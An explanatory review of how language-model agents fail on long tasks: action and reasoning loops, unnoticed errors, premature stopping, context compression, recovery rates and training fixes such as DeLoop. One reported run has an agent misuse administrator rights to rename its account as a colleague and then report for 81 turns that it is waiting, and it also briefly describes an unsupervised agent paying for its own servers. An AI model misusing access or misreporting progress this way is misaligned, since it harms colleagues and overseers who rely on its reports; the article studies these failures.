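# Error recovery, looping and getting stuck in language-model agents

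## What does it mean for an agent to recover, loop or get stuck?

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in many steps. A language model chooses each step, and software tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system carry it out. People use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Mistakes are common in tasks this long. An agent may misread a page, change the wrong customer's account, or settle early on a plan that cannot work. Error recovery means correcting such a mistake and still completing the task. Of the agents that do not recover, some repeat a step that doesn't help, some carry on without noticing the mistake, some stop too soon, and some drift into other work.

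### The agent's cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a text from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model reads this text and produces either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the text and gives the text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, which ends the agent's turn whether or not the work is complete.

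The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and controls when the run stops. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including every action and every result. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

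The *context* is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. In a short run, it holds nearly the whole trajectory, but every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once, and long runs exceed it. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. After this *context compression*, the model may no longer have a record of something it did earlier. The context also preserves mistakes, so if the agent wrote down a false conclusion at step 5, the model may still be reading it at step 50, alongside any later evidence against it.

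### A run that never recovered

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a small simulated software company to test agents. It has internal websites for code, documents and project plans, and a chat program where the agent can message colleagues simulated by another language model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe one run from this company in detail.

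The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It used its administrator rights in the chat program to change the name of its own account to "Alex Turner". It then wrote its question, addressed to Alex, and sent it to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, after 98 actions and 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository and its account still had Alex's name.

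Xu and colleagues mention what appears to be the same episode in a short list of surprising mistakes, though in their account the agent renames "another user". Wang and colleagues worked from the released log of 201 events, so their version is probably more reliable. The earlier account by Xu and colleagues does offer a partial explanation, which is that the agent could not find the right person in the chat and created a shortcut to avoid the hard part of the task. The models in that benchmark are now several generations old, so the run helps show how such a failure unfolds but not how often current agents do such things.

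### The stages of recovery

Engineers who build dependable systems distinguish an error, which is a deviation in the state of a system, from a failure, which is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. An error need not become a failure. To keep this one from doing so, the agent would have had to:

- notice that something was wrong;
- locate the error, here the renamed account and the misdirected message;
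- choose a different course, such as searching the staff directory for Alex;
- repair the damage, by giving the account its old name back and explaining the stray message;
- finish the task.

The agent failed at the noticing stage, and the later stages never began. Wang and colleagues report that two of the results it received showed the evidence, but their record of the run lists no detection or response. If Xu and colleagues describe the same run, however, the agent had already met one obstacle, the missing colleague, and had responded with a new plan, which was to rename the account. An attempt to get around one difficulty can therefore cause the next error, so a change of course doesn't prove that an agent has recovered.

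Most tests of agents record only whether the task succeeded. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, objects that this scores an agent that never noticed a problem the same as one that noticed it but found no way around it. These failures need different remedies, so he measures noticing, replanning and recovery separately.

Noticing is the hardest of these to define, because an observer can see only the agent's words and actions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses a three-level scale for cases in which an action had no effect. An agent gets two points if it acknowledges this and adapts, one if it adapts without comment, and none if it continues as though the action had worked. The middle level is sensible, because an agent that silently tries another button has still responded to the failure.

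Experimenters can study the other stages of recovery by giving agents the information they lack. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) starts agents just after an error and gives them no help, a notice that some earlier action was wrong, the identity of that action, or guidance on how to repair it. If an agent succeeds only once it knows which action was wrong, its difficulty was locating the error.

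Dokme and colleagues also separate *correction*, which is fixing a particular error, from *recovery*, which also requires completing the task. Some of their agents fixed the error but never finished the task, while others passed the task's own test with a duplicate payment still in place. They count a recovery as complete only if the correction lasts until the end of the run and damages nothing the agent should have left alone. Where there is a user, the agent must also follow the service's rules, make no false claims and tell the user about the error. The requirement to tell the user is their own addition and is stricter than most tests. It seems right for a customer whose account an agent has altered by mistake, but less obviously necessary for a typing error in a draft.

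### Ways of failing

An *action loop* occurs when an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result, so it learns nothing new. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find a server it had not yet visited and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time.

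Repetition alone does not make a loop. An agent that checks every minute whether a long computation has finished is right to repeat the same call. If the result changes, say from 40 to 60 per cent complete, the calls are not a loop under Chen and colleagues' definition. The calls are harder to classify if the server returns "still running" twice. A detector that compares only calls and results will flag the second check, even though it showed the agent that the job was still unfinished a minute later. This check differs from a loop because something could have changed between the calls, whereas on the grid nothing could change until the agent marked a server.

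Published counts of repetition therefore need careful reading. OpenHands, the harness that Xu and colleagues used for most of their tests, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, so it could also flag an agent that is patiently checking for a change. Kraishan counts three or more consecutive calls to the same tool as repetition even if the details of the calls differ, so reading three different files in a row counts. He also reports strictly identical repeats separately.

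A *reasoning loop* is repetition within the model's own text. For example, the model works out a sum, doubts the answer, then repeats the same working and the same doubt until it runs out of space. The model makes no tool calls during the loop, so a log of tool calls shows only a long gap. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work, RAGEN, in which training agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour) over many turns could leave them stuck in repetitive reasoning.

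In an *unnoticed error*, the agent takes a wrong step and carries on as if it were right. In an example from Dokme and colleagues, a telephone company's service agent switches on roaming for the wrong line and gets back a success message. Kraishan distinguishes loud failures, which produce an explicit error message, from quiet failures, in which a tool returns a well-formed but wrong value. The roaming mistake fits neither description exactly, because the tool worked and its message was true, but the agent had picked the wrong line. A check on the tool would find no fault, and only a comparison with the customer's request would reveal the mistake.

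*Premature abandonment* means ending a task the agent could still have completed, often by handing in unchecked work. In one run at the simulated company, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent never wrote to her and treated the task as complete.

Stopping is sometimes correct. If the file an agent needs does not exist, the agent should report that and stop. Wang and colleagues count a permitted refusal or a handover to a person as safe termination. Other tasks are possible in principle but beyond a particular model. Xu and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, was better than Llama 3.1 at giving up early on such tasks, which saved steps and money. Whether stopping is premature depends on what the agent could have done, which can be hard to establish even for a single error. Dokme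 and colleagues examined 129 errors before testing any agent on them. They carried out a successful fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed.

In *derailment*, the agent keeps acting, but no longer towards the goal it was given. In several of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted version of the task to its team of agents, and the team worked on that. A derailed agent can look diligent because each step may be competent.

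These categories overlap, and one run can pass through several of them. Wang and colleagues, who used a longer list of labels, gave each failed run an average of 2.9 labels. The agent with the renamed account made an unnoticed error and then got stuck, meaning that it kept running but made no progress. Its waiting resembled patiently checking a slow server, but nobody had asked Alex anything, so there was no reply to wait for. The agent had not abandoned the task, and it had not clearly derailed, because it was still waiting for the information it had set out to get. The 81 turns count as an action loop if the agent kept calling the chat tool, but not if it only kept writing that it was waiting.

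### Correcting a thought and correcting an act

A model that makes a mistake in its reasoning can write the correct version two lines later. The wrong line stays in the context and may still mislead the model, but nothing outside the text has changed. Kraishan writes that once a model uses tools, its mistakes "no longer stay on the page". The agent then has to fix what it changed in the world as well as correct its own account of the world, and it may not know what state the world is in.

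*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it assumes the payment failed and tries again, the customer pays twice. Repeating a step would be harmless in a chain of reasoning, but here the agent should first check whether the charge went through. Conventional software often guards against this by attaching an identifying key to each request so the server can recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, possibly in a different form, so a key derived from the original may no longer match.

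Sah and colleagues sort the effects of actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Renaming the account was reversible because the agent could have changed the name back. A mistaken charge is compensatable because a refund offsets it, though both entries stay on the statement. A message to the wrong colleague is irreversible because a second message can only explain the first. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its context would not undo any of these effects. In the renaming case, the agent would have resumed with no record of the change, but the account would still have had Alex's name.

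Some errors may be impossible to correct even when they are detected quickly. Dokme and colleagues traced selected runs to find when an error became impossible to correct. In every case where they could identify the exact moment, it was when the agent took the erroneous action.

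## How much does recovery matter for finishing long tasks?

An agent has a hundred chances to go wrong in a hundred-step task. Whether it finishes depends on how often it makes errors and how many of them it corrects.

### A formula for success over many steps

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and corrects a share r of its errors. Each step then leaves an uncorrected error behind with probability e(1 − r). If the steps are independent of each other, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

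(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 2%, an agent makes two errors on average in 100 steps. Its chance of success depends heavily on r:

| Errors corrected (r) | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | about 2 in a billion | 34 |
| 80% | 67% | 2% | 173 |
| 95% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 3,465 |

The result depends only on e(1 − r), the rate of uncorrected errors per step, so halving the share of errors that go uncorrected helps as much as halving the error rate. An agent that errs once in 50 steps and corrects 95% of its errors does as well as one that errs once in 1,000 steps and corrects none. Small differences in r matter more as r gets higher. Raising r from 95% to 99% multiplies the length of task the agent can handle by five.

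Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same relation for an agent that never corrects itself, and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would double the length of task the agent can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

### The claim that errors must compound

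Others have used the same mathematics to argue that language models can't do long tasks at all. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a well-known version in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has some chance of taking the answer off the correct path, the chance that the whole answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

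As Sinha and colleagues point out, this kind of calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. The second assumption sets r to zero, as in the top row of the table. A higher r slows the exponential decline but does not end it, because a fixed share of errors still goes uncorrected and one will eventually make the agent fail. The agent in the top row is more likely than not to have failed after 34 steps, while the agent in the bottom row takes more than 3,000 steps to reach that point. The argument therefore rules out long tasks only if agents recover from almost none of their errors.

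### How often coding agents recover

Coding agents recover from most of the errors identified in records of their runs. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) analyzes about 4,000 errors, which a language model extracted and classified from 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 tasks. Passed runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71. Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in passed runs and 73.5% of those in failed runs. Snorkel concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells training data and test environments, which the post advertises to model developers.

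The comparison is also partly circular, because a failed run usually contains an error that the agent didn't fix. Failed runs will therefore have a lower recovery rate almost by definition. The lower rate could also reflect harder tasks, which produce errors that are harder to fix.

The figures are still useful for checking the formula. Agents passed some tasks despite leaving about 5% of their errors uncorrected, so an uncorrected error is not always fatal. In the failed runs, agents made 2.71 errors on average and recovered from 73.5% of them, which leaves about 0.7 uncorrected errors per run. If Snorkel pooled all errors to calculate the recovery rate, more than a quarter of the failed runs must have had no uncorrected error that the classifier found, so something else made them fail. Most of the errors the post describes are obvious, such as a missing command or a refused connection,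 so wrong results without an error message are a likely cause.

Recovery also varies with the type of error. Mistakes in calling command-line programs made up 37% of all errors, and agents recovered from 85% of them. They recovered from only 35% of network errors, and from 16% of the 38 cases in which the system couldn't find the address of a named server. An average recovery rate can hide these differences. Suppose an agent fixes 99% of the most common kind of error, which makes up 90% of its errors, and 20% of the rest. Its overall recovery rate is 91%, but the rarer errors account for 90% of those it fails to correct.

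*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger academic study, gives firmer evidence. It examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, in three harnesses. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then independently checked each failed run. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered, and the other 29% had no visible mistake. Most of these successes could not have happened if r were near zero.

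In each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues looked for the *decisive error*, the one that determined the failure. In half of the runs, the agent had made this error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never correctly recovered. The first sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without a message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

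Zhao and colleagues also report that agents responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. They infer that agents in failed runs neglected the evidence. That may be true of many, but the comparison is uneven because agents in successful runs had the whole run in which to respond. Agents in failed runs had only the steps between the error and the point where it became unrecoverable, a median gap of one step. Some of those counted as not responding may not have received a signal in time.

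Their figures for repair length are easier to interpret. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. An agent still working on the same repair after 12 steps has probably misdiagnosed the problem.

### Whether the chance of failure stays constant

The formula also gives every step the same risk of failure. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this is roughly true of real agents. He used data from the research organisation METR, which had tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took a person.

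Ord proposed that an agent's *hazard rate*, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task given that it has not failed yet, is constant. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long, and a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

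The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow from the curve alone, because the formula makes success decline exponentially for any fixed r. Correcting 95% of errors instead of none only lengthens the half-life. A constant hazard rate would show that e(1 − r) stays the same throughout a task, but not whether e is low or r is high.

The hazard rate also turned out to fall over the course of a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, for how the risk changes over time. The chance of getting through a task of length t is exp(−(λt)^κ), where λ sets the overall level of risk. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents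 Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

Three workers who each succeed half the time on one-hour tasks can have very different success rates on an eight-hour task: 0.4% with a constant hazard (κ = 1), 9% with κ at 0.6, and 22% with the human value of 0.37. Hamilton suggests that humans may correct errors better than models do. He also found that more capable models had lower overall risk but no clear change in κ.

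We would expect a falling hazard rate if agents overcame their early problems, but it can also arise without any recovery. The curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and nobody recorded when each run failed. Ord had already noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would bend the curve in the same way. Even if each task has its own constant hazard rate, the combined curve falls more slowly than an exponential.

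METR's results show that tasks of the same length do differ this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was therefore near 50%, even though chance did not determine the outcome on most tasks.

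Hamilton reports that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fit better for the other seven. The evidence is good enough to reject a single constant hazard for all tasks, but it does not measure how often agents recover.

### Whether one error leads to another

Another way to test independence is to look at what happens just after an error. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a software-repair harness that rejected code edits with serious syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of 2,294 runs had at least one failed edit. An agent attempting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failure the chance dropped to 57.2%.

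Newer models make this kind of mistake less often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two agents that used the SWE-agent harness on the same one-line repair. GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made one clean edit, tested it several times and succeeded.

The drop after a failed edit has two possible explanations. The failure may have made the next attempt worse, for instance because the model copied its own faulty text, or the failed edits may have been the difficult ones, which the agent would have struggled with anyway. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the difficulty the same and change only the history.

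Sinha and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. They wrote the earlier turns of the conversation themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

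Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the history. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models were no less susceptible. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they got worse when the history contained errors.

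With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result more than a plausible continuation. It may also be because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. When Sinha and colleagues showed non-reasoning models only the most recent turns, those models improved. Asking models to recheck their totals was less reliable, because they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

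It is hard to say how much self-conditioning affects working agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled it. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a bad search for other reasons. The addition task also gave the models no sign that a total was wrong, whereas an agent whose program crashes does get one. The experiment doesn't show whether an error left in the context still does harm after the agent has noticed and corrected it.

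If errors lead to further errors, the formula overestimates the chance of finishing a long run, and an early correction helps more than a late one. That might be a reason to keep runs short. The SWE-agent results seemed to support this, since successful runs took a median of 12 steps and unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Its developers suspected that bigger budgets would not improve performance much.

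Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software repairs. Across all tasks, an agent's failed runs tended to be longer, but hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. When they compared runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer. Agents that read more of the code before editing and tested more afterwards did better. However, the same-task comparison is between different agents, and the stronger ones may just happen to test more. Still, it fits a later finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in 2026 that raising the limits on computing in its tests changed how difficult a task agents could solve. An agent that takes more steps can make more errors, but it also has more chances to find and fix them.

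### Agents that run without supervision

Recovery matters most when no one is supervising the agent. AISI (May 2024) tested several leading models as autonomous agents. The best two completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but none that would take more than four hours. On the longer tasks, the models made good initial plans but didn't test their solutions enough or failed to correct early mistakes. Agents have since improved considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a success rate of over 40% on hour-long software tasks, compared with under 5% in late 2023.

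METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed the growth up to then partly to "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution". In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and an agent could hardly finish such work without correcting itself. If the tasks were comparable and the rate of uncorrected errors were constant throughout a task, going from one hour to 27 would mean that this rate had fallen by a factor of 27. Neither condition holds exactly, and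 we can't tell from the horizon how much of the gain came from making fewer errors and how much from correcting more of them.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an agent that has to keep itself running, for example by earning money to pay for its servers, because it never reaches a final step after which it is safe. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps a day, makes errors on 2% of them and recovers from 95% of those errors. By the formula, it has a 37% chance of getting through a day without an uncorrected error, and about a one in 1,100 chance of getting through a week. Many of those errors would lose it only a sale or an hour's work. But if it deleted the only copy of the password to its payment account, it could no longer pay for its servers, and it would have no supervisor to restore access.

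## Why do agents repeat actions that gain them nothing?

An agent's context usually shows which calls it has already made, but the agent may still repeat one. Experiments point to several causes. Compression may have removed the record of the call, the model may be copying text it has just read, or it may be unable to come up with a better next step. Some of the same causes seem to contribute to reasoning loops.

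### How common action loops are

Chen and colleagues turn the idea of an action loop into a rule that a program can check. Let a_t be the tool call at step t and o_t the result. Differences in spacing or in the order of a call's arguments don't count. Step t is then a repeat if

(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) for some earlier step i

A run counts as looping if it contains at least one repeat, and the *loop rate* is the share of runs that loop. The repeated searches on the grid of servers count as a loop under this rule. Later in the same run, the agent marked the server it kept finding, so it was capable of making the useful move.

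Most of the tests use CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves by calling tools. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it could read its full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, looped in 21.3%. Some of the runs that looped may have wasted only one step.

The rule is deliberately narrow. Qwen3-8B also made many near-duplicate calls, such as repeating a call with one argument slightly changed, but it made these more often in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. Trying small variations is often a reasonable way to explore.

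### What happens when the history is compressed

Loops become more common when the harness shortens the agent's history. In the main CodeGym setting, the harness did this whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model wrote a summary to replace everything in between. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose to 57.3% with this limit and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

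Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose similarly, from 33.1% to 61.9%, on the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression. Chen and colleagues also report a 2.9-fold increase, but that figure compares long compressed runs with uncompressed runs of every length, and long runs contain more loops anyway. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without compression, so the effect is not universal.

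To find out why compression has this effect, the researchers took 300 points just after a compression and compared contexts with and without the record of the agent's most recent call and its result. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The model evidently relies on the record to tell that a step is finished.

The exact wording matters little. At points where the agent had looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result worked almost as well as the original text, while a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it made no difference. Agents with summaries listing every action so far still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, perhaps because the model has to write the list itself and then find the relevant entry, whereas the experimenters' line described exactly the call in question.

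Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested the effect of compression more directly. They stopped an agent at 590 points where compression occurred in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. From each point, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the recent history intact or a summary in its place. With the summary, the agent made about 11 more blocked or failed calls per 100 at the first action. It also repeated more of its earlier calls, especially from the second action on. Because only the context differed, the summary must have caused these increases.

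The agent could look up any lost fact again in the apps, so Min and colleagues suspect that it loses its place in the task. Their evidence is how often the agent chose to stop at the last decision before a run ended. Under the tightest limit, it did so in 66.6% of samples with its full history, 44.6% with a summary, and 77.2% when the harness dropped the oldest messages instead of summarising them. Keeping the latest messages word for word may help an agent see that it has finished. However, this does not reliably prevent loops, since dropping old messages on CodeGym produced a loop rate of 65.3%.

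*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports that context compression made GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, take more steps and succeed less consistently from one run to the next. Most compressions did little harm, but a small number caused most of the serious damage.

All these experiments use small limits. A context of 4,096 tokens holds roughly 3,000 words, and Chen and colleagues compressed Gemini's history at 1,400 tokens so that even short tasks would trigger compression. Agents on longer jobs can keep far more before they summarise. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue and replaced its stored actions with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model read the same context and criticised the agent's play. The loop rates from CodeGym probably overstate how often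 compression causes trouble in agents that keep more history, though each of their summaries has to cover more.

A summary can also end a loop. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues found that an agent's actions become steadily more predictable tens to hundreds of turns before it starts to loop. When they tried summarising the history as a remedy, the loop rate fell from 26.7% to 24.5% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.7% to 9.6% for a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The benefit may depend on what the summary replaces. If the recent history is full of near-identical steps, removing them takes away a pattern that the model might continue.

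### Repeating a call that is still in the context

Missing records explain only part of the problem. Under compression, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context, close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history. In another 32.1% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Compression therefore seems to add loops to those that would happen anyway.

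A small chance of error at each step may explain that tendency. Agents with a full history took about 12 steps per task. If each step had an independent 3.3% chance of needlessly repeating a call, a third of runs would contain at least one repeat. A model can therefore use its history correctly at nearly every step and still have a loop rate like the one Chen and colleagues measured.

Agents may also repeat a failed call because they copy it from their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of a faulty one rose from 6% to 54% after the context showed that call and its error message.

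Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call's text rather than the content of the error message. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the call's text with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

These results seem to contradict the CodeGym experiment, in which the record of a call prevented repetition. The results probably differ because Gumaan wrote the faulty calls himself, while Chen and colleagues looked at calls that the agent had chosen and was already inclined to make. Gumaan's models would almost never have produced his faulty calls unprompted, so seeing one could hardly make it less likely. When he let the models run freely and deleted each failed attempt, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because a model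 that always picks its most likely action will make the same choice again in the same context. The copying effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and nobody has shown that it matters in models as large as those people use as agents.

An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find anything better to do. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the repeated call and to the action that later broke the loop. The action that broke the loop was more probable only 49.6% of the time. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studied a related problem in agents that had to find the best of many candidates from noisy measurements. Three models used too many measurements on candidates they had already tested, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Giving the agent a list of ten promising, untested candidates sharply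 reduced this re-testing. These were not strict loops, because a second noisy measurement provides some information, but the models did better when given alternatives.

### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. Under compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. Qwen3-8B's looping runs also took 10.5 more actions on average, and CodeGym allows the agent only 30 turns.

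This doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures. A task too hard for the model could cause both. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to repeat a call, so one that solves an easy task in four steps will rarely loop, even if it is prone to looping. In Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, 4% of the first five actions were repeats, compared with 43% of actions 16 through 20.

A better test is to prevent the repeats and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues added a blocker to the harness that refused to run any call the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs with loops among executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and each refused attempt used up a turn. For this model, repeated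 calls look more like a result of being stuck than the cause.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) provides weaker evidence in the other direction, from a model that had to solve a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates (correlation −0.69). Moderate noise in what the model perceived went with fewer loops and better results. The noise may have helped by breaking the loops, or by making the model try a wider range of moves.

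### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, changes the model itself. It uses the fact that an agent often escapes from a loop later in the same run, and so provides an example of what it should have done:

1. Run the agent with compression on training tasks and flag every repeat.
2. For each repeat, find the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. If there is none, discard the example.
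3. Go back to the context just before the repeat. Label the repeat as the rejected choice and the later action as the preferred one.
4. Train the model on many such pairs to favour the preferred choice.

In the server example, the rejected choice is the repeated search and the preferred one is marking the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers and doesn't check whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs.

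The last step uses *direct preference optimization*, a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a context x, preferred action y⁺ and rejected action y⁻, the training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an action, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The quantity falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one, which can happen even if both become less likely. In this case, training made the preferred actions slightly less likely and the repeats far less likely.

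Both actions in each pair help reduce looping. The model looped in 6.1% of runs with the full method, compared with 37.7% when it only imitated the preferred actions and 41.9% when a random earlier action replaced the preferred one.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed | Loop rate after DeLoop | Success, compressed | Success after DeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
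| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

The larger Qwen models regained most of the success they had lost to compression. The 32-billion-parameter model had solved 46.7% of tasks with its full history. Qwen3-8B's success rate barely rose, but it finished in an average of 4.67 steps instead of 15.00.

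Much of this saving came from answering sooner. At points where the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It was no more likely than before to take the action that had originally broken the loop. On the 164 tasks where it now answered fastest, it solved 30.1% in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model took 13.0 steps to solve the same share. The extra steps had not helped the untrained model solve more tasks, but many of the trained model's quick answers must be wrong too. The small model seems to have learned to stop when it is stuck, which saves money without making it better at the task.

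Chen and colleagues prove that an agent that can't tell repeats from new actions can reduce its loops only by doing less. If every action has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, an agent that averages one repeat per task can take at most five actions. DeLoop did better than that, cutting the share of repeats among the sixth to tenth actions of a run from 22.3% to 4.1%. The trained model still repeated calls when the result had changed.

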